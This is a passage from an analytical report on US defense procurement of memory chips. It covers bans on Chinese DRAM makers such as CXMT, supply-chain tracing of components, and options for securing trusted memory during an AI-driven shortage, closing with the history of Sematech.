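| June 30, 2027 | The Pentagon may not buy listed companies' goods through other sellers | None, because the law exempts components |
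| December 23, 2027 | Section 5949 takes effect for all federal agencies | Barred unless an exception or waiver applies |
| December 23, 2028 | The proposed extra year for commercial products without alternatives ends | Barred unless another exception or a waiver applies |

From mid-2027, the Section 1260H list would stop the Pentagon from buying CXMT memory modules from a reseller. Because components are exempt, it would not stop the Pentagon from buying a computer in which another company had installed the same modules. Section 5949 would block that purchase too, starting six months later.

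Under the lobbying limit, a contractor with no barred memory in its computers could still lose a contract because its lobbying firm also represented CXMT. Law360's *New Chinese Lobbying Law Raises Q's For DOD Contractors* describes companies struggling with the law's broad definition of lobbying and with uncertainty about how the Pentagon will apply it.

### Tracing the memory in a rugged computer

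Suppose a company sells the Army 500 rugged computers for vehicles in 2028. The computers show commanders where their troops are, so they belong to a critical system. The computers, the companies and the parts list in this example are invented.

| Part | Brand on the label | Chips to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Two 16 GB memory modules | Alder | DRAM, power and configuration chips |
| Solid-state drive | Birch | Flash, controller and a small DRAM chip |
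| Network card | Cedar | Processor and DRAM |
| Touchscreen | Dogwood | Controller |

The contractor has to check more than the computer's main memory. The drive might have flash from YMTC and a DRAM chip from CXMT. An Alder module with Samsung DRAM could still break the ban if SMIC made the module's power chip. Because of Part B, the contractor also has to find out what the computer will control. If a soldier can steer a small drone from the touchscreen, the contractor has to check the drone's memory too.

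For the Alder modules alone, the trail has five levels:

| Level | Evidence | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | Alder's name and part number | No, since Alder may buy DRAM from several makers |
| Certification | Alder's signed statement that the part contains no covered chips | Yes under the proposed rule, if nothing gives reason for doubt |
| Assembly | Records matching each batch of modules to batches of chips | Yes for a critical system, if the chip purchases check out |
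| Chip purchase | Invoices leading back to the DRAM maker or its authorized distributor | Yes, together with the assembly records |
| Chip | Markings, electronic maker code and laboratory examination of samples | As a check on the records, but not instead of them |

The contractor could reasonably rely on the certification alone for an office computer, but for these vehicle computers it should also ask for the assembly records and invoices, which the proposed rule doesn't require. The FAR Council considered making contractors supply a hardware bill of materials, a list of every component in a product, but decided against it because few electronics companies used such lists and the cost would be high. The council estimates that a prime contractor will spend an average of 12 hours a year on inquiry and certification. That is enough time to write to four suppliers and file their answers, but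 far too little to reconcile batch records for every chip.

The contractor can quickly check a memory module itself by using ordinary software to read the code that normally identifies the DRAM's manufacturer. A CXMT code is enough to identify the DRAM as CXMT's, but a Samsung code doesn't prove that Samsung made it, because the module's assembler enters the code. The markings on a chip may not identify its manufacturer either. GigaDevice, a chip designer founded by CXMT's cofounder, sells DRAM that CXMT makes for it, so a chip could be correctly labeled GigaDevice and still fall under the ban.

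The module's circuit board may need tracing too. In July, Jamison (2026), in *War Department Seeks Input on DFARS Rule for Printed Circuit Boards*, reported on a Pentagon proposal to ban circuit boards from China and other covered countries, with an emphasis on manufacturing traceability. Depending on its final wording, the rule might bar a module assembled in China from some military systems even if Micron made every chip on it.

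Buying modules that Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron assembled themselves would remove most of these levels, because the brand, the assembler and the DRAM maker would be the same company. The contractor would still have to ask about the power chip and the other small parts.

### Where the tracing breaks down

**Mixed sources** are the most common problem. A module brand may sell the same part number for years while switching among DRAM makers as prices and supply change. Alder could truthfully certify in January that its modules contain only Samsung's chips, then start using CXMT's in June. Some industrial suppliers avoid this by selling modules with a fixed parts list and promising notice before any change. A contractor that can't get such a promise needs a new certification for each delivery.

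Checking a random sample of modules helps, but it is much more likely to catch a supplier that has switched makers than one that used a few odd batches to fill a gap. Suppose 5 percent of the 1,000 modules in the Army order contain CXMT's chips. Checking ten modules would find at least one of them only about 40 percent of the time, and the contractor would have to check about 59 to have a 95 percent chance. If half the modules had CXMT's chips, five checks would be enough to reach that chance.

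In a shortage, a small defense supplier without a long-term agreement may find that authorized distributors have nothing to sell, and may be tempted to buy from an independent broker with 1,000 modules ready to ship. The broker may have bought them from a computer maker's surplus, which came from another distributor, and may have no paperwork for either sale. The Pentagon's rules on counterfeit parts already push contractors toward original makers and authorized dealers, but those rules are meant to keep out fakes. A genuine CXMT module from an authorized CXMT dealer would pass as authentic even though it is barred.

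**Relabeled parts** are an old problem in military electronics. In 2012, a Senate Armed Services Committee investigation found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the defense supply chain, involving more than a million parts. A fraudster can grind the markings off a chip and print new ones, or reprogram the maker code on a module. CXMT's chips were only slightly cheaper than its competitors' in early 2026, so the price difference alone gave little reason to pass them off as Samsung's. A shortage provides a stronger motive, because buyers who can't find Samsung's chips will pay a great deal for them. In a slump, the motive could be a wider price gap. A laboratory can usually detect a relabeled chip by opening the package and comparing the silicon with a chip of known origin, but this destroys the chip being tested, so buyers can check only a sample of their chips this way.

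**Suppliers who won't disclose** may have a legitimate reason, since a list of a module maker's sources and batches can reveal its costs to competitors. The proposed rule allows for this by asking for a certification that doesn't have to name the chipmaker. If Alder refuses even that, the contractor has no sound basis for its own certification and should find another brand. Switching may take time because the new module has to be qualified in the computer, and *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*, another alert from Wiley, warns that some products may need redesigning. The FAR Council estimates an average cost of $50,000 to replace a product that a company resells or uses, and $325,000 to modify one that it manufactures.

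The Pentagon has tried to trace other materials. Caldwell (2026), in *The Pentagon Doesn't Need to Reinvent Supply Chain Transparency*, describes a law that requires contractors to disclose where their rare-earth magnets came from, and gives those who can't 180 days after delivery to set up a tracking system. He calls the tracking requirements "an overlapping mess" and recommends borrowing methods from industry programs that already trace minerals and textiles. Memory should be easier to trace than minerals in one respect, because ore from different mines gets mixed and melted, while a DRAM chip stays in one piece and comes from one of a handful of companies that know which batches they sold to whom. If those companies confirmed batch numbers on request, a contractor could check a broker's account of a chip's origin in a day.

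### Would Apple's purchases make tracing harder?

Apple's plan could worsen the Pentagon's tracing problem, though Akhter doesn't connect the two. The more commercial products contain CXMT's memory, the more often contractors will come across it and the more they will have to spend on checks and replacements.

Suppose a contractor buys 50 batches of modules over several years, and supplier certifications wrongly clear one in ten of the batches that contain barred chips. If 1 percent of the batches on the market contained CXMT's chips, the chance that at least one such batch would reach the government would be about 5 percent. If 10 percent contained them, the chance would be about 40 percent, and the contractor would expect to reject four or five batches, compared with probably none at 1 percent. These figures are invented, but the risk would rise in roughly this way unless certifications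 also became more accurate.

This reasoning largely doesn't apply to Apple's offer. The Pentagon buys very little on the Chinese market, and memory inside a finished iPhone doesn't enter the trade in computer modules. While CXMT's fabs are full, Apple's orders might make tracing slightly easier by leaving fewer chips for module brands. Some of the memory could return to the market years later, because traders in China have long salvaged chips from discarded electronics and sold them as new. But phone memory wouldn't fit most military computers.

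HP and Acer are a bigger concern, even though their laptops with CXMT memory are also sold only outside the United States. American forces abroad sometimes buy office equipment locally, and a laptop from a shop in Germany could look identical to the American version but contain different memory. An overseas repair center could also install a CXMT module in a laptop that left the factory without one. The proposed rule would cover even small local purchases, but buyers would need to know that the same model can contain different chips in different countries.

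Apple's approval could still make tracing harder indirectly, by drawing other computer and module brands to CXMT once it has chips to spare. But brands that want federal customers have a reason to keep separate product lines without CXMT's chips. The Commerce Department is considering a public list of companies that have certified their products as free of barred chips, and contractors could rely on it without further inquiry. If enough brands joined the list, tracing could become easier even as CXMT's share of the commercial market grew.

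## Securing enough trusted memory for defense

A contractor that turns down a memory module of doubtful origin still has to find a replacement. The Pentagon needs very little of the world's memory output, so it could have enough even in a severe shortage if manufacturers reserved a small share for it. But they have little commercial reason to do that, especially when a weapon needs an old type of chip.

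### A small customer with old equipment

Industry estimates usually put all government purchases, including military ones, at 1 or 2 percent of world chip sales, and no published figure shows how much of that is DRAM. The hypothetical Army order of 1,000 modules of 16 gigabytes each would cost about $243,000 at the third quarter's average price. The industry sells that much memory roughly every ten seconds. In 2025, OpenAI alone reportedly secured agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, or about 40 percent of world output, according to CSIS.

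AEI, another Washington think tank, points out that AI companies can outbid defense contractors, so scarce memory goes to them. As a result, smaller customers outside AI face irregular deliveries, longer waits and less room to negotiate, according to Altium's *The Memory Market Shift*. An American supplier may not treat these customers any better. The Foundation for American Innovation's *You're Worried About the Wrong Chips* (2026) reports that Micron decided to wind down its consumer memory business and put its largest customers first.

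The problem is worse for older systems. A radar designed in 2012 may use DDR3 memory and stay in service until 2045, and a newer DDR5 module won't fit its circuit board. Fleischer (2026), in *How AI Broke the Memory Market*, warns that buyers of DDR3 and early DDR4 chips face longer waits and a growing risk that production will end.

### Little public evidence of delayed weapons

As of early December 2026, no published account appears to name a weapons program delayed by a lack of DRAM. IBISWorld's *Designed in the US, Built Abroad* notes that electronics shortages have contributed to some delays in major programs but are not usually cited as the main cause. The best-documented chip delays involve other parts. According to *The Microchip Bottleneck* (Turner, 2026), makers of missile-tracking satellites had to wait up to 18 months for radiation-hardened processors in late 2022. COTS Journal's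 *Twenty-One Days to Reset the Industrial Baseline*, an article on the Pentagon's push for more weapons production, lists rocket motors, guidance seekers and equipment housings as bottlenecks, but not memory.

This is weak evidence that weapons makers have enough memory, because they rarely disclose parts shortages and some may still be using chips they bought before prices rose.

More is known about ordinary computers. On March 24, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, that server prices had risen 35–40 percent and would probably rise another 60–65 percent within six months (*Rising Memory Component Costs*, 2026). For personal computers, it gave a rise of 10–15 percent so far and probably another 20–25 percent over the same six months. Some of these figures may not be price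 increases, because the heading of the table they come from refers to the value of memory in a system's total cost.

Many of the Coalition's members sell through contracts with price ceilings. The Coalition warned that without relief from those ceilings, members would stop offering quotes and agencies would have to buy on the open market, with more delays and a greater risk of getting goods that trade rules exclude. The Coalition speaks for sellers who would gain from higher ceilings, but its warning is believable because few companies will bid for a contract that loses money. GSA later promised consistent and efficient reviews of price increases tied to memory, according to Price Reporter's *GSA Issues Guidance on EPA Requests Related to Memory Price Increases*. It still asked for evidence of the higher costs, although the Coalition had wanted it to accept manufacturers' price lists and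 explanations instead.

### What could help, and when

| Option | When it helps | Main cost | Who loses supply | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-time purchase | Months | Many years of spares at today's price | Other users of the old chip | Spares run out early, or many go unused |
| Shared stockpile | Months | Buying, storing and testing chips | Other buyers while it fills | Programs can't use the chips in store |
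| Redesign | Months for simple equipment, years for weapons | Engineering and testing | Other buyers of the newer chip | The new chip becomes scarce before testing ends |
| Priority orders | Weeks to months | Disruption for suppliers | Commercial customers at the same supplier | Suppliers reject orders or miss dates |
| Purchase commitments | One to three years | Paying for chips nobody needs | Buyers without agreements | Deliveries fall short, or the contract price far exceeds the market's |
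| New fabs | 2027 and later | Billions in subsidies | Nobody directly | Fabs open late or make little that defense can use |

### Buying ahead or redesigning

When a maker plans to stop producing a chip, it usually gives customers a final chance to order. In an invented example, a fleet of radars uses 3,000 memory modules, 4 percent of them fail each year, and the price of a module has risen from $65 to $300. The fleet needs 120 spares a year, so a final order covering 20 years would cost $720,000, compared with $156,000 before the shortage.

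If the chip is still in production, the program could buy two years of spares for $72,000 and wait for prices to fall. But if production is ending, it has to buy all its remaining spares now, using a forecast that could be badly wrong. A higher failure rate than expected, or a decision to keep the radars for another decade, would leave it without enough chips.

Paying the peak price may still be cheaper than changing the equipment. In the mid-2010s, the Pentagon's guidebook on obsolete parts put the average cost of redesigning an assembly at about $1 million, and a complex system at about $10 million. A redesign makes more sense if it replaces several obsolete parts at once. It also takes time, because engineers have to test the new memory in heat, cold and vibration, and sometimes recertify the whole system.

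A shared stockpile would protect against mistakes in any one program's forecast. If one program needed fewer DDR4 chips than expected, another that had qualified the same chip could use the extras. The Pentagon could start by finding out which chips its programs have in common.

Commercial companies are already stocking up. Instrumental's *AI Demand Eats Memory Chip Supply* quotes an industry source who says large manufacturers are placing "buffer stock" orders as memory wait times extend into 2027. Defense stockpiles would add little to the overall shortage, but they could take much of the remaining supply of an old chip type.

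### Moving to the front of the line

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put a priority rating on an order. A supplier that can't deliver every order on time has to fill rated orders before unrated ones. The Pentagon rates most of its contracts, or about 300,000 orders a year, and contractors pass the rating on to their own suppliers. A few of the most urgent programs get a higher rating, which puts their orders ahead of other rated orders.

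Suppose a memory maker has promised a carmaker 10,000 modules for March, and a missile contractor then places a rated order for 500 of the same modules. If the maker has only 10,000 to deliver that month, the contractor gets its 500 and the carmaker gets 9,500. The maker can't charge the contractor more than it would for a comparable unrated order, and the law protects it if the carmaker sues over the late delivery. Because defense orders are small, priority ratings can help the military a lot while delaying only a small share of other customers' orders.

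But a supplier may refuse a rated order for a product it doesn't sell, so the Pentagon couldn't use a rating to bring DDR3 back. Nor could it use one to fill a 20-year stockpile, because the rules forbid using a rating to get more than a contract requires. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers from time to time.

A bigger limit is that American priority ratings don't bind factories in South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make most of their DRAM. The Pentagon signed an arrangement with South Korea in 2023 that lets each country ask the other's companies to put its defense orders first, but the companies take part voluntarily. During a shortage, Samsung would have to choose between a small Pentagon order and one from a cloud company that has promised to buy for years.

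### Promising to buy for several years

Small buyers can get the kind of contract that cloud companies have. By June 2026, Micron had signed 16 of these agreements, nine of them with smaller automotive suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). The contracts run from 2026 through 2030 and set volumes and prices. They are "take-or-pay", so the customer pays even if it no longer wants the memory.

Defense contractors could pool their orders and sign a similar agreement. Suppose they committed to buy 10 million gigabytes a year, a made-up quantity equal to 0.02 percent of world supply, at the third quarter's average price of $15.20 per gigabyte. They would pay $152 million a year. If the market price fell to $5 per gigabyte for the last two years of the agreement, they would pay a total of $204 million above the market price in those years as the cost of insurance against another shortage.

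The government could sign the agreement itself, but agencies generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided. To sign a multiyear contract, an agency needs special authority and money set aside in case it cancels. It may be simpler for contractors to sign and for the Pentagon to agree to cover part of their losses.

Waiting also risks delaying supply. In October, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026) reported that Micron had already committed more than 75 percent of its 2027 output and was mostly discussing 2028 with customers. A defense agreement signed now might therefore bring little memory before 2028.

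The agreement also has to cover the company that makes the memory, because a fixed-price contract with a computer maker offers less protection if the computer maker can't hold its own costs down. Server makers raised prices by up to 45 percent months after customers had signed contracts, according to *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026).

### Which new fabs will serve defense

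Micron (2025) first described an American plan that included about $150 billion for manufacturing and $50 billion for research. It covered two fabs in Idaho, up to four in New York, equipment for packaging HBM, and the expansion of an existing fab in Manassas, Virginia. In July, Micron (2026) raised the total to more than $250 billion through 2035. Five weeks later, Akhter still used the older figure of $200 billion.

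He writes that this investment includes production for defense and aerospace, but that production is only a small part of it. Manassas is the site Micron links directly to those customers, and its expansion costs a little over $2 billion, about 1 percent of the original plan. In May, Micron (2026) said the expansion would quadruple the site's supply of DDR4 wafers, with qualified production by the end of 2026.

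The table combines Micron's dates with the dates Samsung and SK Hynix had announced by early 2026. The New York date comes from the schedule Micron gave in late 2025, before construction moved slightly ahead of plan.

| Fab | Owner | First output | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manassas expansion, Virginia | Micron | End of 2026 | DDR4 and an older type of low-power memory |
| M15X, Cheongju | SK Hynix | 2026 | Mostly DRAM for HBM |
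| First Idaho fab | Micron | Mid-2027 | Advanced DRAM, including for HBM |
| First Yongin fab | SK Hynix | 2027 | Advanced DRAM, including for HBM |
| Second Idaho fab | Micron | Late 2028 | Advanced DRAM, including for HBM |
| P5, Pyeongtaek | Samsung | 2028 | Advanced DRAM, including for HBM |
| First New York fab | Micron | About 2030 | Advanced DRAM |

Swain reports that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said a new fab's production becomes meaningful only gradually, starting a few quarters after the first output. An Idaho fab that opens in mid-2027 would therefore do little for buyers before 2028.

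The makers haven't published how much of this new capacity will go to HBM, and they can change the mix as prices change. Micron plans to add 235,000 wafers a month worldwide. If it used 40 percent of them for HBM, the share ChinaTalk assumed for the three large makers, 141,000 would be left for ordinary DRAM. Most of that would be newer memory, which could go into new military servers and some new weapons but wouldn't fit older ones.

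Manassas is therefore more useful to the military than its share of the spending suggests. Micron is expanding DDR4 production there while the three large makers leave the mass market for it. But defense has to share the output with carmakers, which buy in much larger quantities. Micron's *Virginia expansion advances memory made in the USA* states that about half the cars on American roads have a chip from Manassas. The new DDR4 also comes from a different manufacturing process, so military programs will have to test it before using it. And Micron does most of its packaging and testing in Asia, so a wafer made in Virginia may still have to go there to become a finished chip.

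Even Micron's full plan would leave most memory production abroad. Micron says about 2 percent of the world's memory chips are made in the United States, all in Manassas. CSIS gives a similar figure for the American share of Micron's own output, but this seems to be a mix-up, since Micron sells far more than 2 percent of the world's memory. Senator Schumer's office expects the American share of advanced memory to reach about 10 percent by 2035. That fits Micron's goal of making 40 percent of its DRAM in the United States, which would be about 9 percent of the world's DRAM at a 23 percent share of the world market.

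### Would Akhter's remedy work?

Akhter gives no amounts or dates for the incentives, permits and purchase commitments he wants, and doesn't propose reserving any of the new memory for defense.

**Incentives** have probably influenced where Micron builds more than whether it builds. Its federal grants, worth up to $6.4 billion, equal less than 3 percent of the $250 billion plan. A 35 percent federal tax credit is worth much more, at $7 billion on $20 billion of eligible spending. But Micron attributed its July increase to demand for AI memory, so further subsidies during the boom could pay for fabs it would build anyway. Location matters to the military because a priority rating is binding on a fab in Idaho but not on one in Korea.

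**Faster permits** could help with fabs that don't yet have them. Micron chose its New York site in 2022 but didn't break ground until January 2026, after state and federal environmental reviews. If officials had finished the reviews a year earlier, production might start a year earlier. At the Idaho fabs, construction, equipment and the slow start of production take up most of the remaining time, so permits are no longer the main obstacle.

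**Purchase commitments**, which Akhter treats as a way to build more fabs, would add little capacity at the moment because Micron already has customers for most of what it can make. Their greatest value to defense may be in keeping an old production line open. If the Pentagon and its contractors promised to buy DDR4 through 2035, Micron would have a reason to keep the Manassas line running after carmakers moved to newer memory.

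Cooperation with South Korea could also bring results before any new fab opens. CSIS puts Samsung's and SK Hynix's planned spending on new Korean facilities at more than $500 billion, so Seoul hardly needs to persuade them to build. Washington could instead ask for firm promises that they will fill American defense orders first. The quantities would be small. In return, the United States could offer Korean weapons makers the same priority at Manassas.

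The second Idaho fab will open in a weakening market if prices start to fall in spring 2028, the earliest date that Counterpoint's forecast implies. But Mehrotra expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and can't yet see when it will end. Micron has promised to stay "disciplined" and match its supply plans to the market, which leaves it free to change those plans.

A slump would lower memory prices for defense buyers but put later supply at risk, because Micron might delay its New York project or close a production line with few customers. The government could reduce that risk by paying incentives only as a fab reaches agreed stages of production, and by requiring recipients to keep making older chips for a minimum period. Subsidies that lack such conditions could help build fabs during a glut without securing any of the chips the military needs.

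### Who else is asking for memory

Buyers outside defense are also seeking help from Washington. On June 5, Uko (2026) reported in *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* on an appeal from trade associations whose members include telecommunications companies, automakers and medical device manufacturers. According to CSIS, nine associations asked the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to expand American and allied capacity, use trade deals to strengthen supply chains, steer existing supply toward consumer-facing companies, look for ways to use CHIPS Act money against the shortage, and remove regulatory barriers that limit global supply.

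The request to steer existing supply could work against the military. Priority ratings work well because few orders have them, and if the Commerce Department reserved memory for phones, cars and hospital equipment, defense would be one protected customer among many.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron answered that government action on prices or production could "distort" the market and make the shortage worse. Although they have an obvious interest in saying this while they earn record profits, they are partly right. A cap on the price of ordinary DRAM, for example, would give them another reason to make HBM instead. But the argument has little force against giving defense orders priority, which would redirect a tiny share of output and leave prices alone.

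### The attempt of 1987

The United States tried to solve much the same problem when Japanese companies were overtaking its chipmakers. In February 1987, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, argued that American weapons depended on advanced electronics and that a country could keep its lead in chips only by making them in large volumes. Military orders were too small to support such production, so the task force warned that the armed forces would depend on foreign suppliers if American companies lost the commercial market.

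The task force proposed an institute where companies would improve manufacturing together, rather than a military chip factory. The Pentagon would contribute about $200 million a year for five years. The result was Sematech, an Austin-based consortium of 14 American companies. The government gave it about $100 million a year at first and a total of roughly $850 million by 1996, and its members paid a similar amount.

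Sematech began by developing production methods using memory chips designed by IBM and AT&T. But its members were competitors and didn't want to share their most valuable methods. Within a few years, Sematech was concentrating on the American companies that supplied its members with machines and materials. Micron, a founding member, left in 1992.

By 1993, American companies again led the world in chip sales. Sematech's supporters gave it much of the credit, but Intel's success in processors, Japan's economic troubles and new Korean competition in memory also helped. Irwin and Klenow found in a 1996 paper that membership reduced companies' own research spending by about 9 percent. That suggests Sematech cut duplicated work, but also that companies gained enough from cooperating to have paid for it themselves. Sematech didn't restore the American DRAM industry, and by the end of the 1990s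 Micron was the only large American maker left.

A separate project tried to secure the memory itself. In June 1989, after a DRAM shortage, seven American computer and chip companies announced U.S. Memories, a joint manufacturer that would use an IBM design and require its investors to buy some of its chips. By the time it sought investment, memory prices were falling, and Apple, Compaq and other computer makers declined to join. The project collapsed in January 1990, before building a fab. Pentagon officials who want long-term commitments from buyers today would do better to get them signed before prices fall.
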